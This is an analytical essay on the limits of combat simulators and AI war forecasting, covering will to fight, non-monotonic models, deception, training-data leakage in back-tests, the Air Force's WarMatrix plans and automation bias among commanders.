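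Analysts also often run a simulator too few times. Christenson and Zirkle's loss figures for 73 Easting were averages of three runs. If a side has a 50% chance of winning, 100 runs will usually estimate that chance to within about 10 percentage points, and 10,000 runs to within about one. More runs also show the whole range of results. In *A Stochastic Salvo Model for Naval Surface Combat*, Armstrong compared a model of missile fights between warships with and without randomness. Both versions gave similar average numbers of surviving ships, but he found that the average could be highly misleading about how a battle was likely to end.

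People rarely vary more than a few of a model's settings and tend to trust their intuition about the rest. In *Experiments in Variable Resolution Combat Modeling*, Hillestad, Owen and Blumenthal (1993) ran models with different levels of detail on the same battles and found that intuition about causes and outcomes was often wrong. An AI could make such comparisons routinely.

A better AI with more computing power still couldn't try every combination of settings. Vinyard's model has only 18 settings, but if each had ten possible values, there would be 10¹⁸ combinations. The roughly ten billion runs in his study would cover at most one in 100 million of them. An AI can concentrate its search on the settings where small changes matter, so it should find many problems that people miss.

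Developers can find all these errors by studying the simulator alone. The remaining errors concern how the simulator differs from war.

### Missing variables

Soldiers in most military simulators never panic. *Human Behavior Representation Using the RAND Will to Fight Model* (Hodges, Connable and colleagues, 2019) describes a review of 62 military and commercial games and simulations. In commercial games such as *Close Combat*, soldiers feel fear, sometimes disobey senseless orders and sometimes run away. Nearly all the US military's simulators since the 1960s have used "super soldiers" who do none of these things. These simulators leave out the will to fight, which *Will to Fight* (Connable, McNerney and colleagues, 2018) calls possibly the most important factor in war.

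RAND researchers tested how much human behaviour matters by adding fear to an Army infantry simulator. They borrowed the main ideas of a psychological model Steven Silver developed for *Close Combat* in the 1990s. Each simulated soldier began with traits such as aggressiveness. Coming under fire or seeing friends hit made him afraid, and his traits and experience determined how he reacted. Over 7,840 runs, adding these reactions always changed the results. In one series of face-to-face fights, at least one soldier in ten fled. Hodges and colleagues estimate that leaving out human behaviour skews results by at least 10%, and in a few cases by about 60%.

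Those percentages compare one simulation with another. They show that the results are sensitive to fear, but the model of fear was written for a computer game, and the researchers didn't compare either simulation with a real battle. Their hypothesis, that fear would always change the results to some degree, was also almost certain to be true. Rowland's comparison of field trials with real battles is better evidence that the missing variable has a large effect.

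The natural remedy is to add will to fight to the simulators. Hodges and colleagues were building a will-to-fight model for OneSAF, an Army simulator. ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, quotes an Army corps commander who wants a similar tool for training exercises. But somebody has to supply the values for will. Connable (2022), in *Structuring Cultural Analyses*, lists 29 factors and 61 subfactors that affect a force's will, from a soldier's desire for revenge to corruption in the state. He thinks analysts can use them to explain a force's will but not to measure it.

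Experts have a mixed record of judging the will to fight. The Washington Examiner's *After embarrassing miscues, US seeks better ways to predict will to fight* quotes a senator's complaint that within 12 months, American intelligence had overestimated the Afghans' will and underestimated the Ukrainians'. Before the battle of Verdun in 1916, German intelligence officers mistook French troop rotations for desertions, and their commander expected one quick defeat to make France collapse, but the battle lasted ten months. But Connable credits CIA analysts with judging North Vietnam's leaders correctly for 20 years. In 1968 they wrote that the country had "the will and the resources to continue fighting for a long time".

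The CIA's success suggests that good reasoning can help, at least with a government whose aims are stable. An army's will to fight can change more quickly. In 1968 the American commander in Vietnam called South Vietnam's 18th Division "miserable", but in 1975, as the country was collapsing, the division held off a force three times its size. If the commander was right in 1968, an AI with a perfect measurement of the division's will that year could still have been wrong about 1975.

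Connable (2026), in *From the Editor*, considers it "highly unlikely" that a reliable general model of human will can ever exist. He compares modeling will to military intelligence, which is always incomplete but worth improving. That seems right. An AI that read interviews with prisoners, desertion records and intercepted messages might considerably narrow the range of plausible values for will, and analysts could then run the simulator across that range.

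### When more soldiers make an army lose

A simulator can include every important variable and still give very different results for almost identical battles. *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa, 1991) describes a simple model in which each side decides whether to send for reinforcements based on how the battle is going. In this model, giving an army more strength could make its result worse. Modellers call this behaviour non-monotonic because the result doesn't keep moving in one direction as strength increases.

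In an invented example, Red starts a battle with 1,000 soldiers. Every hour, each side loses soldiers equal to 10% of the enemy's strength at the start of that hour. Blue's commander reviews the position every hour. He calls for 500 reserves once Red outnumbers him by at least 1.5 to 1, and they take two and a half hours to arrive. If Red outnumbers him by at least 2 to 1 at any review before they arrive, he withdraws.

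| Blue's soldiers at the start | Blue sends for reserves | Red's advantage at the last review before they are due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | At once | 2.08 to 1 | Blue withdraws |
| 660 | At once | 1.88 to 1 | Reserves arrive and Blue wins |
| 680 | After one hour | 2.07 to 1 | Blue withdraws |
| 700 | After one hour | 1.95 to 1 | Reserves arrive and Blue wins |

With 680 soldiers, Blue seems just strong enough not to need help, so its commander asks for reserves an hour later than he would have with 660 and gives up half an hour before they arrive.

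Vinyard explored the model that Dewar and colleagues had used. When Blue had 900 soldiers, Red won whenever it had about 2,800 or more. But when Blue had 450, the winner switched back and forth many times as Red grew from 700 to 1,800. Vinyard then made 144 maps of the results, varying which two settings were plotted and the values of the others, and found non-monotonic behaviour in 78. Dewar and colleagues showed that larger models can have the same problem.

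These reversals weaken the modellers' defence that they use models to compare options, not to forecast. *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997), a journal version of the RAND study, points out that such comparisons work only if extra strength never makes a side's result worse. In the invented battle, an analyst who compared 660 soldiers with 680 would advise the army to send 660.

Dewar and colleagues traced the reversals to chaos, in which tiny differences at the start grow until they change the result. Vinyard illustrates chaos by repeatedly replacing a number x with 4x(1 − x). Two sequences that start about 0.0000000000000002 apart look identical for 40 steps but have separated completely by the 50th. The gap roughly doubles at each step, so measuring the starting number a million times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about 20 steps. If battles behave like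 this, a faster computer can't predict who will win, but it can simulate the battle thousands of times from slightly different starting points to estimate the odds, as weather forecasters do.

But as Dewar warned and Vinyard repeats, chaos in a model doesn't prove that war is chaotic. The reversals in the invented battle come from the commander's rigid rules. A real commander who knew that 500 reserves were half an hour away would probably hold on. He could also keep 20 of his 680 soldiers out of the battle and do whatever he would have done with 660. So unless the enemy reacts to the extra soldiers, they can't hurt a commander who makes good decisions. Replacing the scripted commander with a capable AI should remove many of the reversals. Real battles are probably still somewhat sensitive to small changes, because one blocked bridge can delay the reserves by half an hour.

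Modellers often deal with the problem by adding randomness. When Vinyard let the loss rates vary randomly, his measure of non-monotonic behaviour fell by a factor of about 10,000 on average, but some combinations of random settings made it about 100 times worse. Lucas (1997), in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, had already warned that where randomness is added and how much is added can both have substantial effects. Smoother results are easier to use, but they aren't necessarily more accurate. To choose the right amount of randomness, a modeller needs to know how much loss rates vary between similar real battles, which can't be learned by running more simulations.

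### Opponents who adapt

Self-play, in which an AI practises against copies of itself, seems to solve the problem of a clever enemy. Each copy learns to exploit the other's habits until neither has any left to exploit. Suppose an attacker can use either of two roads and the defender can guard only one. The table shows the attacker's chance of success.

| | Defender guards the north road | Defender guards the south road |
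|---|---|---|
| Attack by the north road | 20% | 80% |
| Attack by the south road | 60% | 20% |

If the attacker always used the north road, which looks better, the defender would soon guard it. With enough practice, a good self-play method leads the attacker to choose the north road 40% of the time and the defender to guard it 60% of the time. The attack then succeeds 44% of the time, and neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

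That result depends on both copies playing by the same rules. If the simulator treats the marsh between the roads as impassable, neither copy will practise crossing it or defending it. A real attacker who found a way through the marsh could win easily, and the defender wouldn't have learned of the danger from another billion practice games. The enemy may also want something that the score doesn't measure. Japan's later island garrisons expected to lose the islands but fought to inflict heavy losses on the Americans for each one. Losey reports that Niewood, the Air Force's head of studies, told an audience in November 2026 that "adversaries may think differently than we do" and may put different limits on their technology.

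Acting on a forecast can also make it false. Suppose scouts find the north road unguarded, and an AI gives an attack there an 80% chance of success. The attacker moves troops north, the defender sees them and moves guards to the road, and the chance falls to 20%. Iraqi forces similarly changed their plans in 2003 after the US Army changed its route.

In principle, a good forecaster can allow for such reactions. A forecast of 44% would remain correct even if both sides read it, because neither could gain by changing its strategy. But to calculate the 44%, the forecaster had to know what each side could do and what it wanted, and the calculation left out the marsh.

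More capable AI will make some enemies easier to anticipate, especially those that follow their doctrine closely. But an enemy can also use AI to find surprising moves or to predict what the other side's AI will recommend. If both sides' AI improves equally, neither side necessarily becomes better at predicting the other.

### New weapons and tactics

Davis and Blumenthal wrote in 1991 that revolutionary weapons would enter service throughout the decade and that much of the planning for them had "no experience base". They expected stealth aircraft to have unique advantages at first but to face new defences eventually. The standard scenarios were also obsolete. American analysts had long studied a Soviet attack across the border between East and West Germany and a Soviet invasion of Iran, but German reunification made the first impossible.

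Physics can replace some of the missing experience. Given a new missile's design, an AI could calculate much of its performance before anyone fired it, then correct the calculation using a few test shots. Anyone who thought of controlling a drone through a fibre-optic cable could have worked out that radio jamming wouldn't stop it. It was much harder to foresee that both armies in Ukraine would use such drones in large numbers and how their soldiers would respond.

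A capable AI could generate thousands of ideas like this and discard the physically impossible ones. The resulting list would be useful to armies, because they could prepare for some of the ideas cheaply. But physics can't show which ones the enemy will adopt, and past wars provide little basis for estimating how likely each one is.

The problem shrinks once a weapon is in use. After 50 recorded attacks, an army can usually estimate a drone's hit rate to within about 14 percentage points. The errors are therefore likely to be largest at the start of a war, just after governments have decided whether to fight it. They can grow again whenever the enemy introduces something new.

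### Deception and secrets

AI can already play very well when it can't see everything, and has won games with hidden armies and hidden chess pieces. In those games, it knows what the hidden pieces could be, but in a war, an enemy can have a weapon nobody else knows about and can create false evidence.

Suppose an AI estimates that the enemy is equally likely to attack in the north or the south. In the past, satellites detected tanks massing in the north before 90% of northern attacks and 10% of southern ones. If they detect tanks there now, the chance of a northern attack rises to 90%. A matching report from a second, independent sensor with the same record would raise it to almost 99%. But if the enemy has put inflatable tanks in the north to hide a southern attack, both sensors may be detecting the same decoys, in which case the second report would raise the AI's estimate without providing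 new information.

A better AI would consider this possibility and look for evidence that is hard to fake, such as the fuel deliveries that a real tank force needs. More varied sensors also make deception harder. *U.S. misjudged Ukraine's will to fight Russia, officials admit* (Associated Press, 2022) reports that American intelligence agencies won praise for correctly predicting that Russia would invade Ukraine. Although an invasion force is now difficult to hide, a decision that only a few people know about is much easier to hide, and an AI can't infer it if it has left no evidence.

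Users of combat models usually have to decide for themselves how well a deception has worked. The Dupuy Institute reports that Dupuy multiplied an army's combat power by 1.10 for minor surprise and by about 2.24 for complete surprise. He chose these values by judgement and didn't check them against his own data. With a multiplier of 2.24, an army less than half the enemy's size can match its combat power, so this input can easily decide the battle. An attacker can guess how surprised the defender will be, but a defender can't predict its own complete surprise, because it would already have to expect the attack.

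### Errors that every model shares

Agreement between several models is good evidence only if their errors differ. Suppose five simulators each predict the wrong winner in one attack out of five. All five will be wrong about the same attack roughly once in 3,000 attacks if their errors are independent, but once in five if the errors all come from the same false assumption.

American simulators share assumptions. If nearly all of them use soldiers who never run away, several could predict that a battalion would hold its position under heavy bombardment because none of them lets it flee. An AI agent trained in one of these simulators would learn the same thing. A language model might give the same answer if it drew on studies based on their results. A commander might mistake these for three separate sources of advice, and running the simulators more times wouldn't reveal the error.

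Modellers can reduce the problem by building rival models. Davis and Blumenthal wanted a new office in the Defense Department to sponsor "countermodeling" as well as comparisons between existing models. AI could make countermodeling much easier by writing dozens of simulators, each with a different theory of why units collapse. If the simulators predicted different outcomes for an attack, analysts would know which theories they needed to test. If the predictions matched, analysts could trust the result more, but an AI that wrote all the simulators could have put the same mistake in each, and analysts would need evidence from real fighting to find it.

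### Could a much more capable AI work out how war works?

An optimist could say that these objections underestimate what a far more capable AI would learn from existing evidence. There have been few wars, but each contains millions of smaller events, such as a convoy crossing a bridge or a platoon coming under fire. An AI could learn how these events work from physics, sensor data and every surviving diary and report, then combine what it learned into a model of a campaign. Astronomers can predict an eclipse without having seen thousands of them because they know how the Earth and Moon move.

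Such an AI might also solve some identifiability problems. Reasoning alone can't separate two theories that fit all the available data equally well, but it can show what new evidence would separate them. For example, the AI might work out that ammunition use would show how many defenders had fired, and find the ammunition figure in a supply record that nobody had connected with the question.

This is a strong argument for expecting AI to do much better than today's combat models, especially in engagements, because many of those models are poor. The argument is weaker for campaigns, because small events interact. An AI could know how a platoon usually behaves under fire and how a convoy usually behaves on a damaged road without knowing how a division behaves after three weeks of both. Diaries and reports also contain their writers' explanations, which may be wrong, and soldiers who died early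 left fewer of these records.

The crucial facts about a political decision may be in a few leaders' heads, and those leaders may not have made up their minds. Better reasoning could still help, as the CIA's judgements of North Vietnam did. But an AI can't learn a decision before anyone has made it, so at best it could estimate the odds well.

AI's rapid progress in mathematics is a poor guide to how quickly it will learn about war. Every step of a formal proof follows an explicit rule, so a computer can check the proof as soon as an AI has written it. The AI can fail a million times and keep the attempt that passes. No program can run such a check on a theory of why armies collapse. An AI could prove theorems about a combat model, but it couldn't prove that real battles follow the model. Two AIs could give convincing but incompatible explanations of a failed offensive, and people might wait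 years for a battle that showed which was better.

| Error | Level of war most affected | Does computing power help? | Does data help? | Does better reasoning help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding faults | All | Yes, by running more tests | Rarely needed | Yes, a great deal |
| Too few runs and narrow searches | All | Yes, a great deal | Rarely needed | Yes, by choosing what to try |
| Missing variables, such as will to fight | All | Only to explore possible values | Yes, if someone can measure them | Partly |
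| Sensitivity to small differences | Engagements and campaigns | Gives odds, but not a certain winner | Partly, by showing how much real battles vary | Yes, where crude rules cause it |
| Opponents who adapt | Campaigns and political decisions | Within known rules | Yes, but it goes out of date | Partly, though the enemy can improve too |
| New weapons and tactics | Engagements and campaigns | Yes, for physical performance | After first use | Suggests possibilities, but not reliable odds |
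| Deception and secrets | All, especially political decisions | Very little | Yes, if it is hard to fake | Partly |
| Shared false assumptions | All | No, and it can add false confidence | Yes, from real fighting | Partly, by producing rival models |

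## How could a learned model of war be tested before anyone relies on it?

Armed forces are already buying AI for simulated wars. In November 2025 the Department of the Air Force asked companies about a system called WarMatrix, in which an AI agent would represent "every entity", potentially tens of thousands. Jamming or a cyberattack on one unit could delay orders or supplies elsewhere. At important moments, the program would pause and show a commander a range of outcomes from millions of simulated branches. Existing tools are much slower. Air Force Times describes a wargame whose large models were expected to be too slow to judge four moves in a week, so experts would decide the results and the models would finish running after the game.

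The department asked companies for examples of AI opponents or AI-assisted planning, and for an explanation of how their software would connect to existing simulators. It didn't ask for evidence that any of it matched real combat. It did ask, under the heading "Physics-Based Validation", for results calculated with tools the service had already approved. That would stop an AI from inventing a missile's range, but if the approved simulator is wrong, an AI that agrees with it will be wrong too. The department had no plan in April 2026 to ask for bids, but *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) lists a report that the company CodeMetal won an $80 million agreement for WarMatrix.

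Niewood admitted in November 2026 that the service doesn't really know how to include the fog of war, but he thinks AI "personas of commanders and operators" might help. Losey reports that a retired general at the same event thought they would be especially useful for simulating China, which hasn't recently fought a major regional war that Americans could observe. The lack of such a war also means there is very little to test a simulated Chinese commander against.

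Other projects are also at an early stage. MeriTalk reports a second Air Force request, for AI wargames that test whether the service's personnel systems would cope with a major war. In the Marine Corps tournament that began this month, human players will have a language model to help them review their games, according to Harper. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) describes a NATO research group that was following commercial progress and working out which military uses make sense. British companies have access to Ukraine's combat images, which they can use to test whether an AI recognises a tank but not whether it understands a campaign. Public descriptions of these projects mostly cover goals and features, not tests against real operations.

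### Official rules

The US Department of Defense's 2024 rules require a model to be validated for its intended use and then accredited, which means officially judged good enough for that use. A simulator approved for training tank crews would therefore need separate approval before anyone used it to predict a campaign. Lawrence complained about unvalidated models in 2010, which suggests that such rules may not achieve much by themselves.

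Newer policies put more weight on speed. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) explains that a Pentagon strategy from January 2026 requires the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. The validation rules are an internal instruction, so the board could presumably waive them. In June, a presidential memorandum made "assurance", meaning that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but assigned no office to provide it and no money for it.

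Kane and Chaudhry support removing many of the old barriers, but they object that the department hasn't built enough capacity to evaluate what it adopts. In May it increased the number of AI companies cleared for its most classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. Thirty days may be enough to test an AI on missile engagements, but it is far too short to test one on campaigns.

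### Back-testing an AI that knows who won

A past war is a poor test of a language model's forecasts if the model's training data includes the outcome. A model trained after February 2022, given the facts as they stood that month and asked whether Kyiv will fall, can draw on later reports of what happened. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) cites research showing that instructions in the prompt don't stop a model from using information from its training data.

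Even a faint memory can greatly improve a score. Researchers usually grade probability forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Suppose an AI with no leaked information would give Kyiv a 20% chance of holding out. Since Kyiv did hold out, that forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If traces of later articles move the forecast halfway to the truth, from 20% to 60%, the score falls by three-quarters, to 0.16. Zhang and Stadie show that leakage inflates scores most when an outcome surprised people and the training data covered it well. Many of the battles people would most like to use as tests meet both conditions.

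Auditors often look for leakage by checking whether a model does better on events from before its training cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie compared five leading models' performance on older and newer questions, using only questions settled at least 30 days after the cutoff, so none of the answers could have leaked. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, apparently because a model's knowledge of the world goes stale. They proved that no number of questions is enough to distinguish leakage from this effect using forecasts and outcomes alone.

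Zhang and Stadie suggest two ways to separate legitimate knowledge from leaked answers. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while leaked answers stop when the training data end, so a sudden jump in error at that date is a sign of leakage. Auditors can also compare the tested model with a similar one whose training ended before any of the events. If the tested model's error is 0.05 higher on questions about events after its training data end, and the clean model's is 0.02 higher on the same questions, leakage accounts for the other 0.03. Zhang and Stadie applied their methods to leading models, including five that looked suspicious under the ordinary check, and found no significant leakage in those five at the dates they tested. Back-tests can therefore be worth running if there is a good reference for comparison.

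The choice of questions can also give away the answer. If a researcher now writes a question dated 2025 about Iran closing the Strait of Hormuz, the choice of topic is a hint. Date limits on searches don't fully prevent such hints. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a date-limited search that returned an article about the Electoral College that was relevant only because of the events of 6 January 2021.

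Registering forecasts in advance avoids all of these problems. The developers would give an independent body the exact version of the AI, its prompts and its probabilities before the event. They could register a forecast for each possible plan of attack, and the body would score only the forecast for the plan the commander used. This would have made Dupuy's Gulf War forecasts much easier to judge. Armed forces could seal secret forecasts until the war was over. But a useful record might take years to build, and by then a newer AI would probably have replaced the one that made the forecasts.

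### How well AI forecasts world events

AI is now about as good as the best human forecasters at ordinary questions about future events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the humans made their forecasts in 2024 and haven't competed since. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its point is fair, and the institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

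Competitions between AI and current human forecasters have had similar results. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 2026 gap could easily be chance, but four of the professionals still did better than every individual AI. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) notes that AI forecasters held five of the top ten places in another competition, the Metaculus Cup, in August 2026.

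A forecaster can get a good score with very little knowledge, so these results should be compared with simple baselines. If one crisis in ten becomes a war, a forecaster who always answers 10% gets a Brier score of 0.09 without reading anything about any crisis. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters also receive the current price from a prediction market, a good estimate that military planners often lack. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 forecasters scored worse than they would have by copying the price, and that none clearly beat it after allowing for the number of forecasters tested.

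AI does less well without that help. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gave models only the question, with no news or prices. Four Claude models, all now superseded, had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for always giving the average frequency. Of the questions settled after the models' training, only 34 concerned geopolitics. On those, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229. With so few questions, that difference is weak evidence about which model is better at geopolitics, but it is a reason not to assume that a new version will forecast as well as the old one.

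Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models gave worse forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster and might then change course abruptly. They had finance and epidemics in mind, but casualties in a war that escalates until one army collapses could follow the same pattern.

### The test on the 2026 war with Iran

The 2026 war with Iran began after several leading models had finished training. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) uses 42 questions with checkable answers, set at 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March. For each question, a model received news articles published before the relevant moment and gave a probability.

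The models reasoned best about economics and logistics. After attacks on oil tankers, a Qwen model concluded that Iran would use the Strait of Hormuz as a weapon even if this hurt its own exports, because the country was fighting for survival. Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued that insurers could effectively close the strait by cancelling cover for ships.

The models were less consistent about politics. Just before the American attack, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave heavy weight to reports of progress in the Geneva talks and answered that the United States might well keep relying on pressure and diplomacy. Gemini also gave Britain a much higher chance of joining the war than the other models did, apparently because opposition politicians were demanding it.

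This is impressive reasoning but a weak test of forecasting, and Li, Li and Zhou don't present it as a benchmark. All 42 questions came from about a week of one war, so one wrong belief about Iran's leaders could have led to many wrong answers. The researchers chose which moments to ask about afterwards, partly by asking five people in the region what they remembered most vividly, so the questions may contain hints. Some were easy, such as whether attacks on tankers could make oil prices volatile. No question could test what Iran would have done if the United States had attacked differently.

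### How many cases are enough?

Suppose that backing the larger army picks the winner 60% of the time and that an AI is really right 70% of the time. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there and want an 80% chance of finding one that is. The number of independent battles they need is:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.6)]² ≈ 181

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% standards, and the square roots measure how much chance affects each result. The test would need about 740 battles if the AI were right only 65% of the time, and about 20 if it were right 90% of the time. The calculation assumes that the researchers already know the simple rule's accuracy. If they had to measure it on a separate set of battles, they would need about 360 in each set.

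Drone crews in Ukraine fly far more than 181 missions a day, so there are enough engagements of that kind for the test. States have fought only about 100 wars with each other since 1816, which is too few to test predictions about whole wars. Even The Dupuy Institute's test on 76 battles would have had only about a 40% chance of detecting a ten-point advantage.

Battles from the same war also provide less information than independent battles, because many involve the same armies and commanders. Suppose the AI is tested on 180 battles, ten from each of 18 wars, and its results within a war have a correlation of 0.3. The 180 battles then provide only as much information as 180 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 49 independent battles.

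It takes much less evidence to show that a model is bad than to show that it is good. One campaign was enough to discredit ATLAS. Probability forecasts also help reveal a bad model, because giving a 99% chance to something that doesn't happen is a much worse mistake than giving it a 55% chance.

### Testing predictions about a change

None of these tests shows whether an AI can predict the effect of an intervention. Field exercises in which sensors record where each unit is and which simulated shots hit could show this, at least partly. An army could toss a coin before each mock attack to decide whether the attackers get an extra company, and ask the AI in advance how much the company will raise the success rate. If the company really raises it from 40% to 70%, about 84 mock attacks would usually be enough to detect an effect. The coin toss prevents the problem in the invented archive of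 200 attacks.

Such experiments should be small. Davis, Bigelow and McEver concluded in *Analytical Methods for Studies and Experiments on “Transforming the Force”* (1999) that large exercises are good for discovering unexpected problems and seeing how well headquarters really work, but seldom prove that an idea works because they cover too few situations. They also thought that armed forces too often saved money by adding experiments to exercises designed mainly for other purposes.

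Soldiers in an exercise know that nobody is trying to kill them, so an AI could predict every mock attack correctly and still be badly wrong about a real one, as Rowland's work on field trials suggests. Exercises are a much better test of its predictions about movement, detection and communication.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests causal predictions in Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build and defend civilisations. An AI reads a report on the state of the game and forecasts what will happen, both in the original game and in a copy with one thing changed. The researchers then run both versions to check the forecasts. This can show whether an AI distinguishes causes from correlations, but only within Freeciv, which is not a validated model of war.

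*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in a test about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, which begin with "if", than on ordinary ones. Even a good conditional forecast may not be causal, for the same reason that second brigades looked harmful in the archive.

One possible solution is to make separate forecasts for every combination of the other relevant facts, then compare cases that differ only in the commander's decision. That could take a thousand or more forecasts, which would be tedious for a person but easy for an AI. The comparison can still mislead if an important fact is missing. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* claims that the company's AI can make causal forecasts when one person will soon make a decision that is hard to reverse, and the AI knows the full context. A general's order might be such a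 decision, but it would be very hard for the AI to know the full context in a war.

### Uses that don't need a validated forecast

An AI may find weaknesses in a plan even if it can't predict a war. Davis, Bigelow and McEver wanted planners to focus less on the cheapest plan under standard assumptions and more on plans that work under many different ones. Suppose an AI tests two plans for capturing a town, each under the same 200 combinations of uncertain assumptions. Attacking at once across the only bridge is faster under the expected conditions but fails in 120 combinations. Waiting for bridging equipment is slower but fails in 30. If nearly all of the 120 failures happen because the enemy destroys the bridge, the staff know the first plan's main weakness, and engineers can check how easily the enemy could destroy the bridge.

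The 30 failures don't mean that waiting has a 15% risk of failure, because the 200 combinations aren't equally likely and nobody knows how likely each one is.

The same runs can help rank the unknowns. If the result depends heavily on the state of the bridge and hardly at all on the number of enemy tanks, the next reconnaissance flight should look at the bridge. In a study of how to stop an armoured invasion, Davis and colleagues found that slowing the enemy's advance was critical. They used the study to choose questions for field experiments, such as how quickly a new headquarters could learn to direct long-range weapons against many moving targets. The ranking can't include unknowns that the simulator leaves out, so experts should add those to the list.

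An AI can also suggest questions. Claude's point about insurers could have been useful even if it wasn't a reliable forecast, because a planner could have called a few insurers and asked what would make them cancel their cover.

### Will users treat the output as a prediction anyway?

A serious objection to these uses is that commanders will believe the numbers they see on a screen. The Air Force encourages this by requesting "decision quality data", "authoritative assessments", and displays of "risk corridors" drawn from millions of branches. If a plan fails in 15% of the simulated branches, a busy commander will probably conclude that it has a 15% risk of failing in a real war.

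Kane and Chaudhry warn of automation bias, the tendency to defer too much to a machine. They think language models make it worse because their recommendations are fluent and precise. They cite research on the bias but don't measure it among officers who use wargames. They also report that US Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven system, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people may have shared the checking, but the pace left little time to question the targets.

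Older simulators provide more direct evidence. The overcautious American units of 1991 and the officers who thought they couldn't cross certain regions had learned false lessons about war from simulators, though they used them for training rather than forecasting.

People don't always defer to simulations, however. Ugaki overruled the umpires in a war game before Midway, and Hitler ignored Beck's war game. Kane and Chaudhry expect soldiers to stop using AI systems they have learned not to trust. Leaders might accept a simulation when it supports the plan they prefer and dismiss it otherwise, in which case even an accurate model would do little good.

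Some precautions are easy to take. Commanders could write down their own estimates before seeing the AI's, which would make it obvious when they had simply adopted its answer. The display could list the assumptions under which a plan fails instead of showing a percentage. When it does show a percentage, it could also show how the same version of the AI and a simple rule have scored on similar cases. For most campaigns and nearly all political crises, there would be no such scores to show.
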